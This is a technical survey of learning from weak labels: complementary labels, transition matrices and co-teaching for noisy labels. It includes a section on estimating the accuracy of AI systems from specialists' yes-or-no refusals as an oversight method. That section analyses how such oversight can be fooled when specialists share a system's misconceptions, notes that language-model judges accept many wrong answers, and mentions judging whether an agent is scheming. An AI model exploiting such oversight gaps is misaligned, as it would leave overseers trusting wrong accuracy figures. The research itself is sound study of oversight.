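Suppose a three-class classifier is given an image of a wolf and assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "wolf", 0.3 to "dog" and 0.1 to "fox". The logarithmic loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, is 0.51 for wolf, 1.20 for dog and 2.30 for fox. These add up to 4.01. The label "not a fox" gives a rewritten loss of 4.01 − 2 × 2.30 = −0.59, and "not a dog" gives 4.01 − 2 × 1.20 = 1.61. Each label comes up half the time, so the average is 0.51, which is the ordinary loss for "wolf".

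The 2017 method worked only with losses that, like the ramp loss in PU learning, meet a symmetry condition. This excluded the logarithmic loss. *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2018) derives the version above, which holds for any loss and any classifier.

If the loss counts mistakes, the formula gives an error rate of K − 1 times the share of photographs on which the classifier predicts the class that the label rules out. With ten classes, a classifier that predicts the ruled-out class on 3 percent of photographs has an error rate of 27 percent. Researchers can therefore choose settings and decide when to stop training without clean labels. Yin and colleagues later used complementary labels to estimate the accuracy of AI systems.

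### How much accuracy is lost

In 2017 Ishida and colleagues trained linear classifiers on handwritten digits, with 500 training examples per class. Accuracy was about 95 percent when there were three digits to tell apart and below 60 percent when there were ten.

They also compared the two kinds of label directly. Determining the class of one example takes K − 1 complementary labels, so they gave complementary labels to K − 1 times as many examples as they gave ordinary labels. The table shows the accuracy of small neural networks, in percent, on five of their tasks.

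| Task | Classes | Ordinary labels only | Complementary labels only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial waveforms | 3 | 85.3 | 86.0 | 86.9 |
| Pen-written digits | 10 | 61.7 | 41.1 | 66.9 |
| Motor faults | 10 | 75.2 | 40.5 | 77.6 |
| Postal digits | 10 | 43.7 | 28.5 | 59.3 |
| Letters | 25 | 11.9 | 6.5 | 31.0 |

On the ten-class tasks, nine complementary labels helped much less than one ordinary label, as the information count suggests. But adding complementary labels to the ordinary ones improved accuracy on every task in the table, so they look more useful as a supplement than as a replacement.

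The loss in accuracy was larger on photographs. The best result on CIFAR-10 in the 2018 paper was 36.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for random guessing. *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reached 90.8 percent with ordinary labels and a different network.

### Unbiased estimates can give poor gradients

Part of that gap comes from overfitting. In one of the 2018 experiments, the estimated risk fell below zero after about 100 passes through the data, and test accuracy peaked at about the same point. Ishida and colleagues applied the non-negative correction from PU learning to each class separately, which helped.

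Chou, Niu and colleagues (2020) argued in *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead* that the trouble lies in the unbiased approach itself. The criticism came from within RIKEN, where Chou did the work as an intern. The co-authors were Niu, Sugiyama and National Taiwan University's Hsuan-Tien Lin.

Their argument concerns the gradient, which the training algorithm uses to adjust the network and lower the loss. The gradient of the rewritten loss is correct on average over all the labels a photograph might have received, but each photograph has only one. In the wolf example, the true loss is 0.51, but the rewritten loss is either −0.59 or 1.61, depending on the photograph's label, and that same label is used every time the photograph comes up in training.

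With ten classes the swings are larger, because the formula subtracts nine times the loss for the named class. It subtracts 62 if the network gives "cat" a probability of one in a thousand, and 124 if the probability is one in a million. As in PU learning, the subtracted loss has no upper limit, so the estimated risk can keep falling while the network learns almost nothing about trucks.

Chou and colleagues tested this by drawing a new random complementary label for every photograph on each pass through the data. The estimated risk fluctuated but did not stay below zero, whereas with fixed labels it became very negative. So the formula is correct, but it relies on averaging over random labels, which doesn't happen in training when the labels are fixed.

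Their alternative starts from the formula for counted mistakes, which is minimized by predicting the ruled-out class as rarely as possible. They then replace the count with a smooth loss, such as −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the ruled-out class. This loss can't go below zero. Its gradient is slightly biased but varies much less from label to label. On CIFAR-10, with a DenseNet network, the mean squared error of this gradient was about 250 times smaller than that of the unbiased gradient.

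With ResNet, another standard image network, the unbiased method reached 10.9 percent on CIFAR-10, barely better than guessing. The best corrected version from 2018 reached 37.4 percent, and the new loss reached 47.1 percent.

### When people choose which class to rule out

All of these experiments used artificial labels that a computer drew uniformly. *CLImage* (Wang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), a study from Lin's group, collected real labels through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw a photograph with four randomly chosen classes and picked any one that was wrong. Three workers labeled each photograph, and the work paid 3 cents per ten photographs.

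The workers did not choose labels uniformly. On CIFAR-10 they favored "airplane" and "automobile" overall, but when the photograph showed a vehicle they leaned toward animals such as "bird" and "cat". These labels are easy to choose but less informative, because a network learns more from the label "not automobile" on a photograph of a truck than from "not bird".

Yu and colleagues had anticipated the problem in 2017. They put the workers' habits into a transition matrix, whose truck row gives the probability of each complementary label for a truck. The diagonal is zero because they assume nobody rules out the true class. During training, they use a method called forward correction, which multiplies the classifier's class probabilities by this matrix to predict the probability of each complementary label, then compares the result with the actual labels.

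To estimate the matrix, Yu and colleagues needed five or ten correctly labeled, unmistakable examples of each class. They trained a network to predict the complementary labels, then ran it on these examples. Its average prediction for the trucks, for instance, is the estimate of the matrix's truck row.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of artificial labels. The table gives accuracy in percent, against 90.8 with ordinary labels.

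| Classes that the labels could name | True matrix | Estimated matrix |
|---|---|---|
| All nine wrong classes, equally often | 73.4 | 43.0 |
| All nine, some more often than others | 78.8 | 70.6 |
| Only three or fewer of the nine | 85.3 | 84.6 |

Bias in the choice of labels helped, provided the method could account for it. In the extreme case, if every truck were labeled "not a cat" and no other class ever were, that label would identify trucks. *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (2026) builds on this idea, but reports that people spread their choices more evenly across the classes than AI annotators do.

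Human labels were much harder to learn from than artificial ones. With one label per photograph and forward correction using a uniform matrix, Wang, Mai and colleagues got 64.2 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 from uniform artificial labels and 34.8 percent from human ones. Because CIFAR-10 already has clean labels, they could measure the workers' actual matrix, but using it raised accuracy from human labels only to 38.1 percent. On a twenty-class dataset, the measured matrix helped far more, raising accuracy from 8.0 to 20.3 percent, close to the 21.5 percent from uniform artificial labels.

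They concluded that labeling errors did the most damage. On CIFAR-10, 3.9 percent of the human labels ruled out the true class. A perfect classifier would predict the ruled-out class on exactly those photographs. The formula multiplies that share by nine, so the classifier's estimated error rate would be 35 percent.

Researchers could remove the bias by asking workers yes-or-no questions about randomly chosen classes, so that workers no longer choose the class themselves, but this wouldn't remove the errors.

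### Ruling out several classes at once

A volunteer who can rule out one class can often rule out more. Feng, Kaneko and colleagues (2019), in *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels*, imagine a computer that picks a random set of classes and asks whether the true one is among them. A "no" rules out the whole set. If the set contains s classes, the rewritten loss is:

ℓ̄ = (sum of losses over the remaining classes) − ((K − 1 − s)/s) × (sum of losses over the ruled-out classes)

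With ten classes, the weight on the subtracted part is 8 when s is 1, 3.5 when s is 2 and 1.25 when s is 4. When s is 9, the weight is zero, leaving only the ordinary loss. Extra labels therefore shrink the part of the formula that causes overfitting.

Even when Feng and colleagues ruled out about half of the ten CIFAR-10 classes per image on average, the unbiased formula with the logarithmic loss reached only 18.0 percent accuracy on ResNet. A simpler loss, the negative logarithm of the total probability given to the remaining classes, reached 75.4 percent.

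Feng and colleagues use only the "no" answers. *Risk-Consistent Multiclass Learning from Random Label-Subset Membership Queries* (2026) derives a single risk formula that also uses the "yes" answers, which narrow the true class to the set in the question.

### Labels selected completely at random

Yu and colleagues' method needs some clean labels to estimate its matrix, and the other methods above need the complementary labels to be chosen uniformly. *Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited* (Wang, Ishida and colleagues, 2023) avoids both requirements by treating each class as a separate problem.

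Under the "selected completely at random" assumption, every photograph without a cat has the same chance of being labelled "not a cat", whatever else it shows. The chance can differ between classes, so "not a cat" may be common and "not a frog" rare. A photograph can have any number of these labels from none to K − 1, where K is the number of classes.

Under this assumption, the photographs labeled "not a cat" are a random sample of all the photographs without cats, and the rest are unlabeled. This is PU learning with the classes swapped, because the researchers have confirmed negatives and unlabeled photographs, and need to find the positives among the unlabeled ones.

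Suppose that 100 of 1,000 photographs show cats, and 300 of the other 900 have the label "not a cat". A cat detector flags 15 of those 300, or 5 percent, so it should also flag about 5 percent of all 900, or 45. If it flags 125 photographs in total, about 80 of them show cats, and it has missed about 20. Its error rate is therefore about (45 + 20)/1,000, or 6.5 percent.

For a general loss, let π be the share of photographs that show cats and π̄ the share labeled "not a cat". E_N is an average over the photographs with that label, Eᵤ is an average over the rest, and g is the detector. The risk for cats is:

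R(g) = (1 − π) E_N[ℓ(g(x), −1)] + (π̄ + π − 1) E_N[ℓ(g(x), +1)] + (1 − π̄) Eᵤ[ℓ(g(x), +1)]

The first term is the loss on photographs without cats. The other two recover the loss on cats by the same kind of subtraction as in PU learning. Wang, Ishida and colleagues add up the risks for all K classes, train the detectors together, and predict the class whose detector gives the highest score. The middle term is usually negative, so this method also needs a correction for overfitting.

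Researchers can count π̄ directly, but they have to know or estimate π. Estimating π requires some photographs without cats that look unlike any photograph of a cat. This condition is more plausible than the corresponding one in PU learning, since a photograph of a ship satisfies it.

The assumption holds if a computer chooses the questions at random and people answer them correctly, but it fails for the Mechanical Turk labels. Workers are more willing to say "not a bird" about a truck than about a cat, so vehicles are overrepresented among the confirmed non-birds, much as daytime wolves were among the confirmed wolves. Wang, Ishida and colleagues accept that the human labels fit none of the standard assumptions.

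They tested their method on these labels anyway, using all three for each photograph. With ResNet, it reached 42.0 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 41.1 percent for the best of nine other methods, a difference within the variation between runs. On the twenty-class version, it reached 20.1 percent, against 8.1 percent for the best of the others and 5 percent for guessing. Forward correction had reached about the same accuracy as the new method did there, using one label per photograph and a matrix measured from clean labels. The new method needed the class shares but no such matrix. On CIFAR-10, it was still less than half as accurate as a network trained on ordinary labels.

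In *Intra-Cluster Mixup*, Mai and Lin (2025) found that the common training technique of blending pairs of photographs and their labels creates wrong complementary labels. If a photograph of a truck labeled "not a cat" is blended with one of a cat, the label no longer fits the picture. To reduce these errors, they blend only photographs from the same cluster of similar images, and they report substantial improvements on both artificial and real-world labels.

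*CAVA* (2026) describes a way to score each complementary label to find the wrong ones, which can then be removed or converted into ordinary labels. If the label "not a cat" is wrong, for example, the photograph must show a cat.

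## Evaluating AI with specialists who can only rule answers out

A cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient may still be sure that the heart is not the cause. That judgment is a complementary label, and Yin and colleagues base their proposal for overseeing AI on such labels. They observe that experts specialize more narrowly as problems get harder, so nobody may be able to answer a question that spans several fields. Each specialist may still know whether the answer lies in their own field. The proposal, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, uses these partial judgments to estimate how often an AI system is right.

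### One specialist per question

Suppose a hospital wants to test an AI system that reads case notes and assigns each illness to cardiology, neurology, oncology or gastroenterology. The hospital has one specialist in each field. For each case, it picks one of the four at random and asks whether the illness belongs to that specialist's field. A yes gives an ordinary label and a no gives a complementary one. The AI system classifies the same cases separately.

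One case in four reaches the right specialist, so 1,000 cases produce about 250 confirmations and 750 refusals. This holds even if most of the patients have heart disease, because the computer picks a specialist at random, regardless of the case. Each wrong field is therefore equally likely to be the one ruled out, so the uniform assumption holds.

Yin and colleagues' protocol also applies to problems that nobody knows how to break into parts, because each specialist answers a narrow question about the whole task.

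### Estimating accuracy from refusals

Let A be the system's true accuracy, K the number of options, and q the share of refused questions on which the system avoids the ruled-out option. When the system is right, which happens with probability A, it always avoids that option. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the chance that the specialist ruled out that particular one is 1/(K − 1). Therefore:

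q = A + (1 − A) × (1 − 1/(K − 1)) = (A + K − 2)/(K − 1)

Solving for A gives the estimate:

Â = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

If the hospital's system avoids the ruled-out field in 93.3 percent of the refused cases, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.933 − 2, or about 80 percent. This is the formula for counted mistakes from complementary-label training, applied here to evaluate a system that someone else has already trained.

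The estimate is correct on average, but it is noisy. With n refusals, the variance of q is q(1 − q)/n, and multiplying q by K − 1 multiplies its variance by (K − 1)². After substituting for q, the variance of the estimate is:

(A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n

With n ordinary labels, the variance would be A(1 − A)/n. Dividing the complementary-label variance by this gives 1 + (K − 2)/A, the number of complementary labels needed to match one ordinary label.

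The protocol also produces K − 1 refusals for every confirmation, without extra work. The last column of this table shows how much the variance falls when the hospital uses those refusals as well as the confirmations.

| Options | True accuracy | Refusals needed to match one confirmation | Variance reduction from adding the refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 46% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 11 | 21% |
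| 16 | 0.8 | 18.5 | 45% |
| 16 | 0.2 | 71 | 17% |

The price of a label depends on both the number of options and the system's accuracy, but the benefit of adding refusals depends mostly on accuracy. With more options, each refusal carries less information, but there are more refusals per confirmation, and the two effects nearly cancel. This suits the intended use, since a system that surpasses human experts should be right most of the time.

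To combine the two kinds of label, Yin and colleagues take a weighted average of the two accuracy estimates and give more weight to the less noisy one. If nₒ is the number of confirmations and n_c the number of refusals, the best weight for the confirmations is:

w = (A + K − 2)nₒ / (A n_c + (A + K − 2)nₒ)

In the hospital example, this comes to 0.54. The formula depends on A, which the hospital is trying to find, so in practice the hospital uses an estimate of A. Taking that estimate from the same data introduces a small bias that disappears as the data grow. Yin and colleagues also derive a maximum-likelihood estimate, the accuracy that makes the observed counts most probable. It gave nearly the same results.

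They also prove error bounds for finite samples. The simplest bound holds whatever the system's accuracy. With four options, it requires about 6,600 ruled-out answers to guarantee an estimate within 5 percentage points of the truth 95 percent of the time. But if the true accuracy is 80 percent, the variance formula suggests that about 860 would be enough.

If the hospital has only one system to test, it could use fewer questions by sending each case to the specialist in the field the system chose. Every yes or no would then show whether the system was right. For the same precision, random routing needs about 2.2 times as many questions when there are four options and the system's accuracy is 0.8, and about 13 times as many when there are 16 options and its accuracy is 0.2. But labels from random routing do not depend on any system's answers, so the hospital can collect them once and use them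 to compare many systems, including ones built later.

### Tests with simulated specialists

Yin and colleagues ran their experiments without human specialists. They used datasets with known answers, and a computer generated the confirmations and refusals from the answer key. They describe the work as a proof of concept and say that collecting real superhuman tasks would have cost too much.

The first experiments used standard multiple-choice benchmarks. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, MedQA has questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and MATH-MC is a multiple-choice version of a mathematics problem set. The experiments tested GPT-5-nano and, for mathematics, GPT-4.1-nano, both small OpenAI models from 2025. On most benchmarks, they compared an estimate from 300 ordinary labels with one from 300 complementary labels. For GPQA, which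 is small, they used 120 of each. The combined estimate uses the ordinary labels plus K − 1 times as many complementary ones.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. The figure after each ± is the average estimated standard deviation. The "all questions" column shows accuracy on the complete dataset, measured with the answer key.

| Benchmark | Options | All questions | Ordinary labels | Same number of complementary labels | Combined |
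|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 78.0 | 78.3 ± 2.4 | 77.0 ± 8.0 | 78.0 ± 1.8 |
| MedQA | 4 | 92.7 | 92.9 ± 1.5 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 91.9 ± 1.1 |
| GPQA | 4 | 59.5 | 64.2 ± 4.4 | 59.2 ± 9.4 | 65.1 ± 3.3 |
| MATH-MC | 5 | 44.2 | 47.6 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 7.7 | 44.9 ± 2.4 |
| MATH-MC, with written reasoning | 5 | 83.9 | 84.9 ± 2.1 | 80.4 ± 5.0 | 83.9 ± 1.6 |

The spreads are about what the variance formulas predict. Complementary labels alone sometimes came closest to the full-dataset figure, as on GPQA, but this was luck, since their standard deviation was 9.4 points. The combined estimate was off by 1.4 points on average, compared with 1.9 for the ordinary labels alone, but its advantage is mainly its smaller spread.

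These results confirm the arithmetic but provide little evidence about real specialists. A computer generated the refusals exactly as the proof requires, so the estimates had to be correct on average. The benchmarks also don't divide expertise between answer options. All four answers to a GPQA chemistry question are about chemistry, so no one specializes in just one of them.

Two other datasets are closer to the intended setting. In EDINET-Bench, which Ishida helped build, the task is to assign Japanese companies' financial reports to one of 16 industries, each of which could plausibly have its own analyst. Medical Abstracts contains summaries of medical papers sorted by type of disease. Yin and colleagues chose it because they knew of no public medical benchmark whose classes matched medical specialties.

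| Dataset | Ordinary labels | Complementary labels | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDINET-Bench, 496 reports | 19.4 ± 7.1 | 10.8 ± 16.5 | 18.0 ± 6.5 |
| EDINET-Bench, 3,269 reports | 21.7 ± 2.9 | 26.6 ± 5.9 | 22.6 ± 2.6 |
| Medical Abstracts | 70.4 ± 1.0 | 68.8 ± 1.1 | 69.7 ± 0.7 |

With 16 industries, 496 reports yield about 31 confirmations and 465 refusals. When accuracy is around 20 percent, an estimate from the refusals alone has a standard deviation of 16.5 points, so an unlucky sample could give a negative estimate. Adding the refusals to the confirmations reduces the standard deviation only from 7.1 to 6.5 points. Sending each report to the analyst for the industry the system chose would have reduced it to about 1.8 points. On Medical Abstracts, where the system was right more often and there were fewer classes, the refusals cut the variance by roughly 40 percent.

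### Using the estimate to design agents

Yin and colleagues then used the labels to improve a system. ADAS and AFlow are programs in which a language model proposes workflows for answering questions, tests them, and uses the scores to propose better ones. A workflow might call a model several times, for example to draft, criticize and revise an answer. The score is normally accuracy on questions with known answers, but Yin and colleagues replaced it with either q or the accuracy estimate Â.

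The search used 120 validation questions each for mathematics and Medical Abstracts, and 88 for GPQA. On separate test questions, the workflows found by ADAS and AFlow beat all the hand-designed ones on all three datasets. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | ADAS, scored by q | ADAS, scored by Â | AFlow, scored by q | AFlow, scored by Â |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 47.2 | 42.4 | 47.2 | 47.2 |
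| MATH-MC | 88.1 | 84.2 | 86.5 | 86.8 |
| Medical Abstracts | 61.6 | 67.8 | 68.5 | 68.9 |

For each program, the main comparison with hand-designed workflows uses whichever score worked better, which slightly biases the comparison toward the search. Some of the improvement may also come from trying many designs, which can help even when the scores are poor. The scores were very noisy on GPQA. With one complementary label per validation question, the standard error of a design's estimated accuracy was about 12 points, compared with 5 for ordinary labels. Comparing designs on the same questions cancels some of that noise.

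The differences between the two scores are puzzling because Â is q multiplied by a constant, minus another constant. Converting q to Â magnifies real differences between workflows exactly as much as it magnifies noise, and it never changes which workflow ranks first. The scores can therefore lead to different results only if the search program is sensitive to the size of the numbers, or through chance differences between runs. Yin and colleagues instead attribute the differences to the larger variance of Â, which they say does more harm on hard tasks. They leave a systematic study of the choice between the scores to future work.

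For Medical Abstracts, the best workflow that ADAS found first lists the medical principles in an abstract and then uses that list to classify it. AFlow's best workflow writes a review, generates several candidate answers and picks the most consistent. Yin and colleagues take these workflows as evidence that complementary labels shape how an agent reasons as well as how accurate it is. That seems too strong, because the language model that proposes the workflows might have produced similar designs with any reasonable score guiding the search.

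### When specialists are wrong

Yin and colleagues argue that choosing the specialist at random and asking a simple yes-or-no question greatly reduce the potential for systematic bias. But the specialists, like the crowdworkers, can still give wrong answers, and the formula magnifies those errors.

Suppose the hospital's system is right 80 percent of the time, and specialists wrongly reject 10 percent of the cases that belong to their field but make no other mistakes. Of 1,000 cases, 250 reach the right specialist, who wrongly rejects 25. Specialists correctly reject the other 750, for a total of 775 rejections.

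On the 25 wrongly rejected cases, the system gave the correct field 20 times, and each of those answers counts against it. On the 750 correct refusals, it was wrong 150 times and picked the ruled-out field in a third of those, or 50. It therefore chose a ruled-out field in 70 of 775 cases, or 9.0 percent. Multiplying by three gives an estimated error rate of 27 percent, so the estimated accuracy is about 73 percent instead of 80.

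Only 3.2 percent of the refusals in this example are wrong. The crowdworkers who labeled photographs for Wang, Mai and colleagues had error rates of 2.8 to 5.2 percent across four datasets. Specialists know much more than those crowdworkers, but they would also face much harder questions.

If a share e of the refusals is wrong and those mistakes have nothing to do with the system, the expected estimate is:

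e + A(1 − Ke)

With four options and e at 3.2 percent, a perfect system would score about 90 percent. Better systems lose more points, but they still rank above worse ones as long as Ke is below 1. The protocol can therefore still be used to choose between systems despite these mistakes, but it is less suitable for deciding whether a system meets a fixed standard, such as 95 percent accuracy.

The hospital would have two warning signs. The system would still score 80 percent on the confirmed cases, so the two estimates would disagree. The hospital would also see about 225 confirmations instead of the expected 250. A shortfall of 25 in 1,000 cases is less than two standard errors, so the hospital would need several thousand cases to be reasonably sure it wasn't chance. Wrong confirmations could also hide the shortfall by raising the count. To find individual bad refusals, the hospital could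 try a scoring method such as *CAVA*, but that requires a small set of correct labels.

Mistakes that specialists share with the system are more dangerous, because they can make the system look better than it is. The system gets 200 of the 1,000 cases wrong. Suppose that on 100 of these, the specialist for the field it chose has the same misconception and would accept the case. Random routing sends 25 of the 100 to that specialist. This removes 25 of the 50 refusals that would have counted against the system, leaving 25 out of 725 refusals in total. The estimated accuracy rises from 80 to 90 percent, and collecting more labels only makes the hospital more confident in the wrong number. Specialists and AI systems may well share misconceptions, since the systems learn from text that specialists wrote.

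Replacing the specialists with language models would make labels cheap but could worsen this problem. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested models as judges of 4,530 answers to questions about solar cells. When given no reference answer, the best judge accepted 46.6 percent of the wrong answers that came from database queries. Two smaller judges accepted 53.9 and 72.3 percent.

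### When the options don't fit the fields

The protocol assumes that every question belongs to exactly one specialist. A stroke damages the brain by blocking or bursting a blood vessel, so a neurologist and a cardiologist might both claim it. If the hospital's system answers "neurology" and the case goes to the cardiologist, the cardiologist's yes counts as an ordinary label for cardiology, and the system is marked wrong. When no specialist claims a case, the system gets too much credit. None of the four answers is right, but the refusal comes from a randomly chosen specialist and rules out the system's answer only a quarter of the time, so on average the formula gives the system a quarter of the credit for a correct answer.

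Refusals already in hospital records could not replace random questions. Doctors send patients with chest pain to cardiologists, so "not the heart" is recorded mostly for patients who seemed to have heart disease. An AI system is most likely to make the same wrong guess in those cases. If it chose the ruled-out field in two thirds of its mistakes instead of one third, an accuracy of 80 percent would look like 60 percent. Yin and colleagues warn of a similar bias if raters choose the most plausible wrong option themselves. They also require confirmations and refusals to come from the same mix of questions, which existing records would not guarantee.

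A harder problem for oversight is that many tasks, such as judging whether a million lines of code are safe to run, have no list of options. The program might have several faults or none, so a cryptographer who finds nothing wrong with the encryption has not ruled out one of K answers. The program is safe only if every part is. A single specialist can therefore show that it is unsafe, but clearing it requires all of them and possibly someone who understands how the parts interact, and converting q into an accuracy does not remove that requirement.

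Even narrow questions may have no clear yes or no. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that current oversight methods assume one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. In its example, experts may disagree about how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI agent is scheming. Breaking up a task still helps if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but how often that is true of alignment research is unknown.

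For tasks without fixed options, *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) proposes that the weak supervisor give a critique instead of a label. It argues that a supervisor may be able to give useful criticism without solving or judging the whole task, and reports that training on such critiques improved a stronger model on reasoning and alignment benchmarks. A critique can apply to an essay or a program as easily as to a multiple-choice answer, but it has no known statistical relationship to the system's accuracy, so it cannot replace the estimate that Yin and colleagues get from refusals.

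## Co-teaching: two networks that filter each other's data

The methods so far correct for weak labels with a formula that depends on how the labels arose. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) uses a simpler method, which discards the examples whose labels are probably wrong and trains on the rest. It has no clean labels for comparison, so it identifies the likely errors from the order in which neural networks learn their training examples.

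### Correct labels first, wrong labels later

A large network can memorize its entire training set, even if the labels are random, but it doesn't do so right away. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) gave random labels to between 20 and 80 percent of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on images not used in training peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels, then fell as they fitted the random ones.

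The likely reason is that correctly labeled examples share patterns. A network that learns what a wolf's muzzle looks like lowers its loss on thousands of wolf photographs at once. If a volunteer accidentally labels a fox "wolf", the network can't learn that label from a pattern shared with many other photographs, so it has to memorize the example individually, which takes longer. Arpit and colleagues found signs of such shared patterns when they trained 100 networks from different random starting points for a single pass through the data. The networks consistently got some real examples right and others wrong, while random examples differed much less in difficulty.

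Partway through training, a large loss suggests a wrong label. Small-loss selection keeps the examples that the network currently fits best and ignores the others.

Gui, Wang and Tian (2021) later gave a theoretical explanation of why selecting small-loss examples works, in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025), which has authors at RIKEN AIP, followed the whole course of training for a two-layer network. Each example in its model has one part that depends on the true class and another that is pure noise, and the labels flip at random. Under certain conditions, the network at some point in training assigns every training example to its true class, including the mislabeled ones. At that point, every correct label has a loss of at most log 2 (about 0.69) and every wrong label has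 a loss of at least log 2, so the loss separates them perfectly. With further training, the network memorizes some of the wrong labels and its test error rises. The proof covers only random errors, and the paper leaves errors that depend on the example to future work.

### One batch, step by step

Han and colleagues trained on batches of 128 examples for 200 epochs, or passes through the data. Co-teaching starts with two networks, f and g, which have the same design but different random starting weights. The user also supplies τ, an estimate of the share of labels that are wrong. The algorithm shuffles the data at the start of each epoch and then does the following for each batch:

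1. Network f calculates its loss on every example in the batch and picks those with the smallest losses.
2. Network g does the same with the same batch.
3. Network f takes a training step using only g's picks.
4. Network g takes a training step using only f's picks.

After each epoch, the algorithm updates the share of examples to keep:

R(T) = 1 − τ × min(T/Tₖ, 1)

Here T is the number of epochs so far, and Tₖ is the number of epochs over which the share falls. Han and colleagues set Tₖ to 10. The networks start by training on all the examples, because wrong labels do little harm at first and an untrained network's losses are a poor guide to which labels are wrong. The share then falls to 1 − τ before the networks can memorize the wrong labels.

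Suppose 45 percent of the labels are wrong and τ is 0.45. A typical batch of 128 has about 70 correct labels and 58 wrong ones. In the first epoch each network trains on all 128 examples. After five epochs it trains on 99, and from the tenth on it trains on about 70. If ranking by loss separated the examples perfectly, those 70 would be the correctly labeled ones.

Even perfect sorting would let some errors through, because the number of correct labels varies from batch to batch. Roughly one batch in seven has 64 or fewer correct labels, so at least six of the 70 examples picked from it must be mislabeled.

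### Why the networks exchange their picks

If one network trained alone on its own small-loss examples, its mistakes would reinforce themselves. Suppose it keeps a photograph of a fox mislabeled "wolf". Training on that photograph lowers the loss for the wrong label, which makes the network more likely to keep the photograph next time.

With two networks, f's mistaken pick is used to train g instead of f. Because g started from different weights, it may have a large loss on the fox, even after that training step. If the loss stays large, g will not pick the photograph for f, so f's error is not reinforced. Han and colleagues compare this to students checking each other's exam papers, since people have trouble finding mistakes in their own.

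*Robust Collaborative Learning with Noisy Labels* tested this explanation on CIFAR-10, with 45 percent of the labels changed to a neighboring class. Wrong labels produced smaller gradients, which built up more slowly, when two networks exchanged picks than when one network trained on its own. On average, 79 percent of the picks had correct labels with co-teaching, compared with 68 percent for the single network.

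The exchange did not always make the picks cleaner. When half the labels were wrong and the errors were spread evenly over the other classes, about 84 percent of the labels each approach picked were correct. Co-teaching was still 2.5 percentage points more accurate on test images.

The exchange can only stop errors that the two networks don't share. They have the same design and receive the same data, so a mistake that stems from the data will probably appear in both.

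### Results on three image datasets

Han and colleagues added two kinds of class-conditional label noise to MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose original labels are essentially clean. Symmetric noise spreads random errors evenly over the other classes. In pair-flip noise, the wrong labels for a given class all name the same other class, to imitate labelers who confuse two similar things.

Pair-flip noise is harder to learn from than symmetric noise at the same rate. If 50 percent of the labels flip symmetrically among ten classes, the correct label is still nine times as common as any single wrong one. With 45 percent pair-flip noise, 55 percent of the examples in each class have the correct label and 45 percent share the same wrong one. If the pair-flip rate were above 50 percent, the wrong label would be more common, and a network could not learn the right answer without further information.

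Co-teaching was given the true noise rate, and each experiment was run five times with a nine-layer network. The version of MentorNet tested is a single network that selects its own small-loss examples. Decoupling trains two networks only on examples where their predictions differ. Forward correction keeps every example and models the noise with an estimated transition matrix. The table shows test accuracy in percent, averaged over the last ten epochs.

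| Dataset and noise | Standard training | Forward correction | Decoupling | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pair-flip 45% | 56.5 | 0.2 | 58.0 | 80.9 | 87.6 |
| MNIST, symmetric 50% | 66.1 | 79.6 | 81.2 | 90.1 | 91.3 |
| MNIST, symmetric 20% | 94.1 | 98.8 | 95.7 | 96.7 | 97.3 |
| CIFAR-10, pair-flip 45% | 49.5 | 6.6 | 48.8 | 58.1 | 72.6 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 48.9 | 59.8 | 51.5 | 71.1 | 74.0 |
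| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 76.3 | 84.6 | 80.4 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
| CIFAR-100, pair-flip 45% | 32.0 | 1.6 | 26.1 | 31.6 | 34.8 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 25.2 | 41.0 | 25.8 | 39.0 | 41.4 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 20% | 47.6 | 61.9 | 44.5 | 52.1 | 54.2 |

Co-teaching came first in all six tests with heavy noise, and forward correction came first in all three with light noise. Comparing Co-teaching with MentorNet shows how much the second network adds. On CIFAR-10, it added 14.5 points with pair-flip noise but only 2.9 with heavy symmetric noise.

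With pair-flip noise, forward correction reached 0.2 percent accuracy on MNIST, far below the 10 percent expected from guessing. This suggests that the network had learned to predict the replacement class instead of the true one. Han and colleagues attribute this to a poor estimate of the transition matrix.

Averaging over the last ten epochs puts standard training at a disadvantage, because by then the network has memorized many wrong labels. Stopping earlier would give better results, and even a validation set with wrong labels can help to choose when to stop. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods with and without early stopping on images of bowel tissue. With 50 percent symmetric noise, co-teaching beat standard training by 82.8 to 52.3 percent in the last epochs. When the stopping point was chosen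 using noisy validation labels, standard training won by 93.0 to 87.7 percent. But when the label errors depended on the image, co-teaching stayed ahead even with this way of stopping, by 89.6 to 76.3 percent.

### How many examples to keep

In the NeurIPS reviews of *Co-teaching* (2018), two of the three reviewers objected that the method assumes the noise rate is known. One asked what would happen if the value were too low or too high. The paper includes such a test on MNIST, and the table shows accuracy in percent for different values of τ.

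| Noise | Half the true rate | Three quarters | True rate | 1.25 times | 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair-flip 45% | 66.7 | 77.9 | 87.6 | 97.9 | 69.5 |
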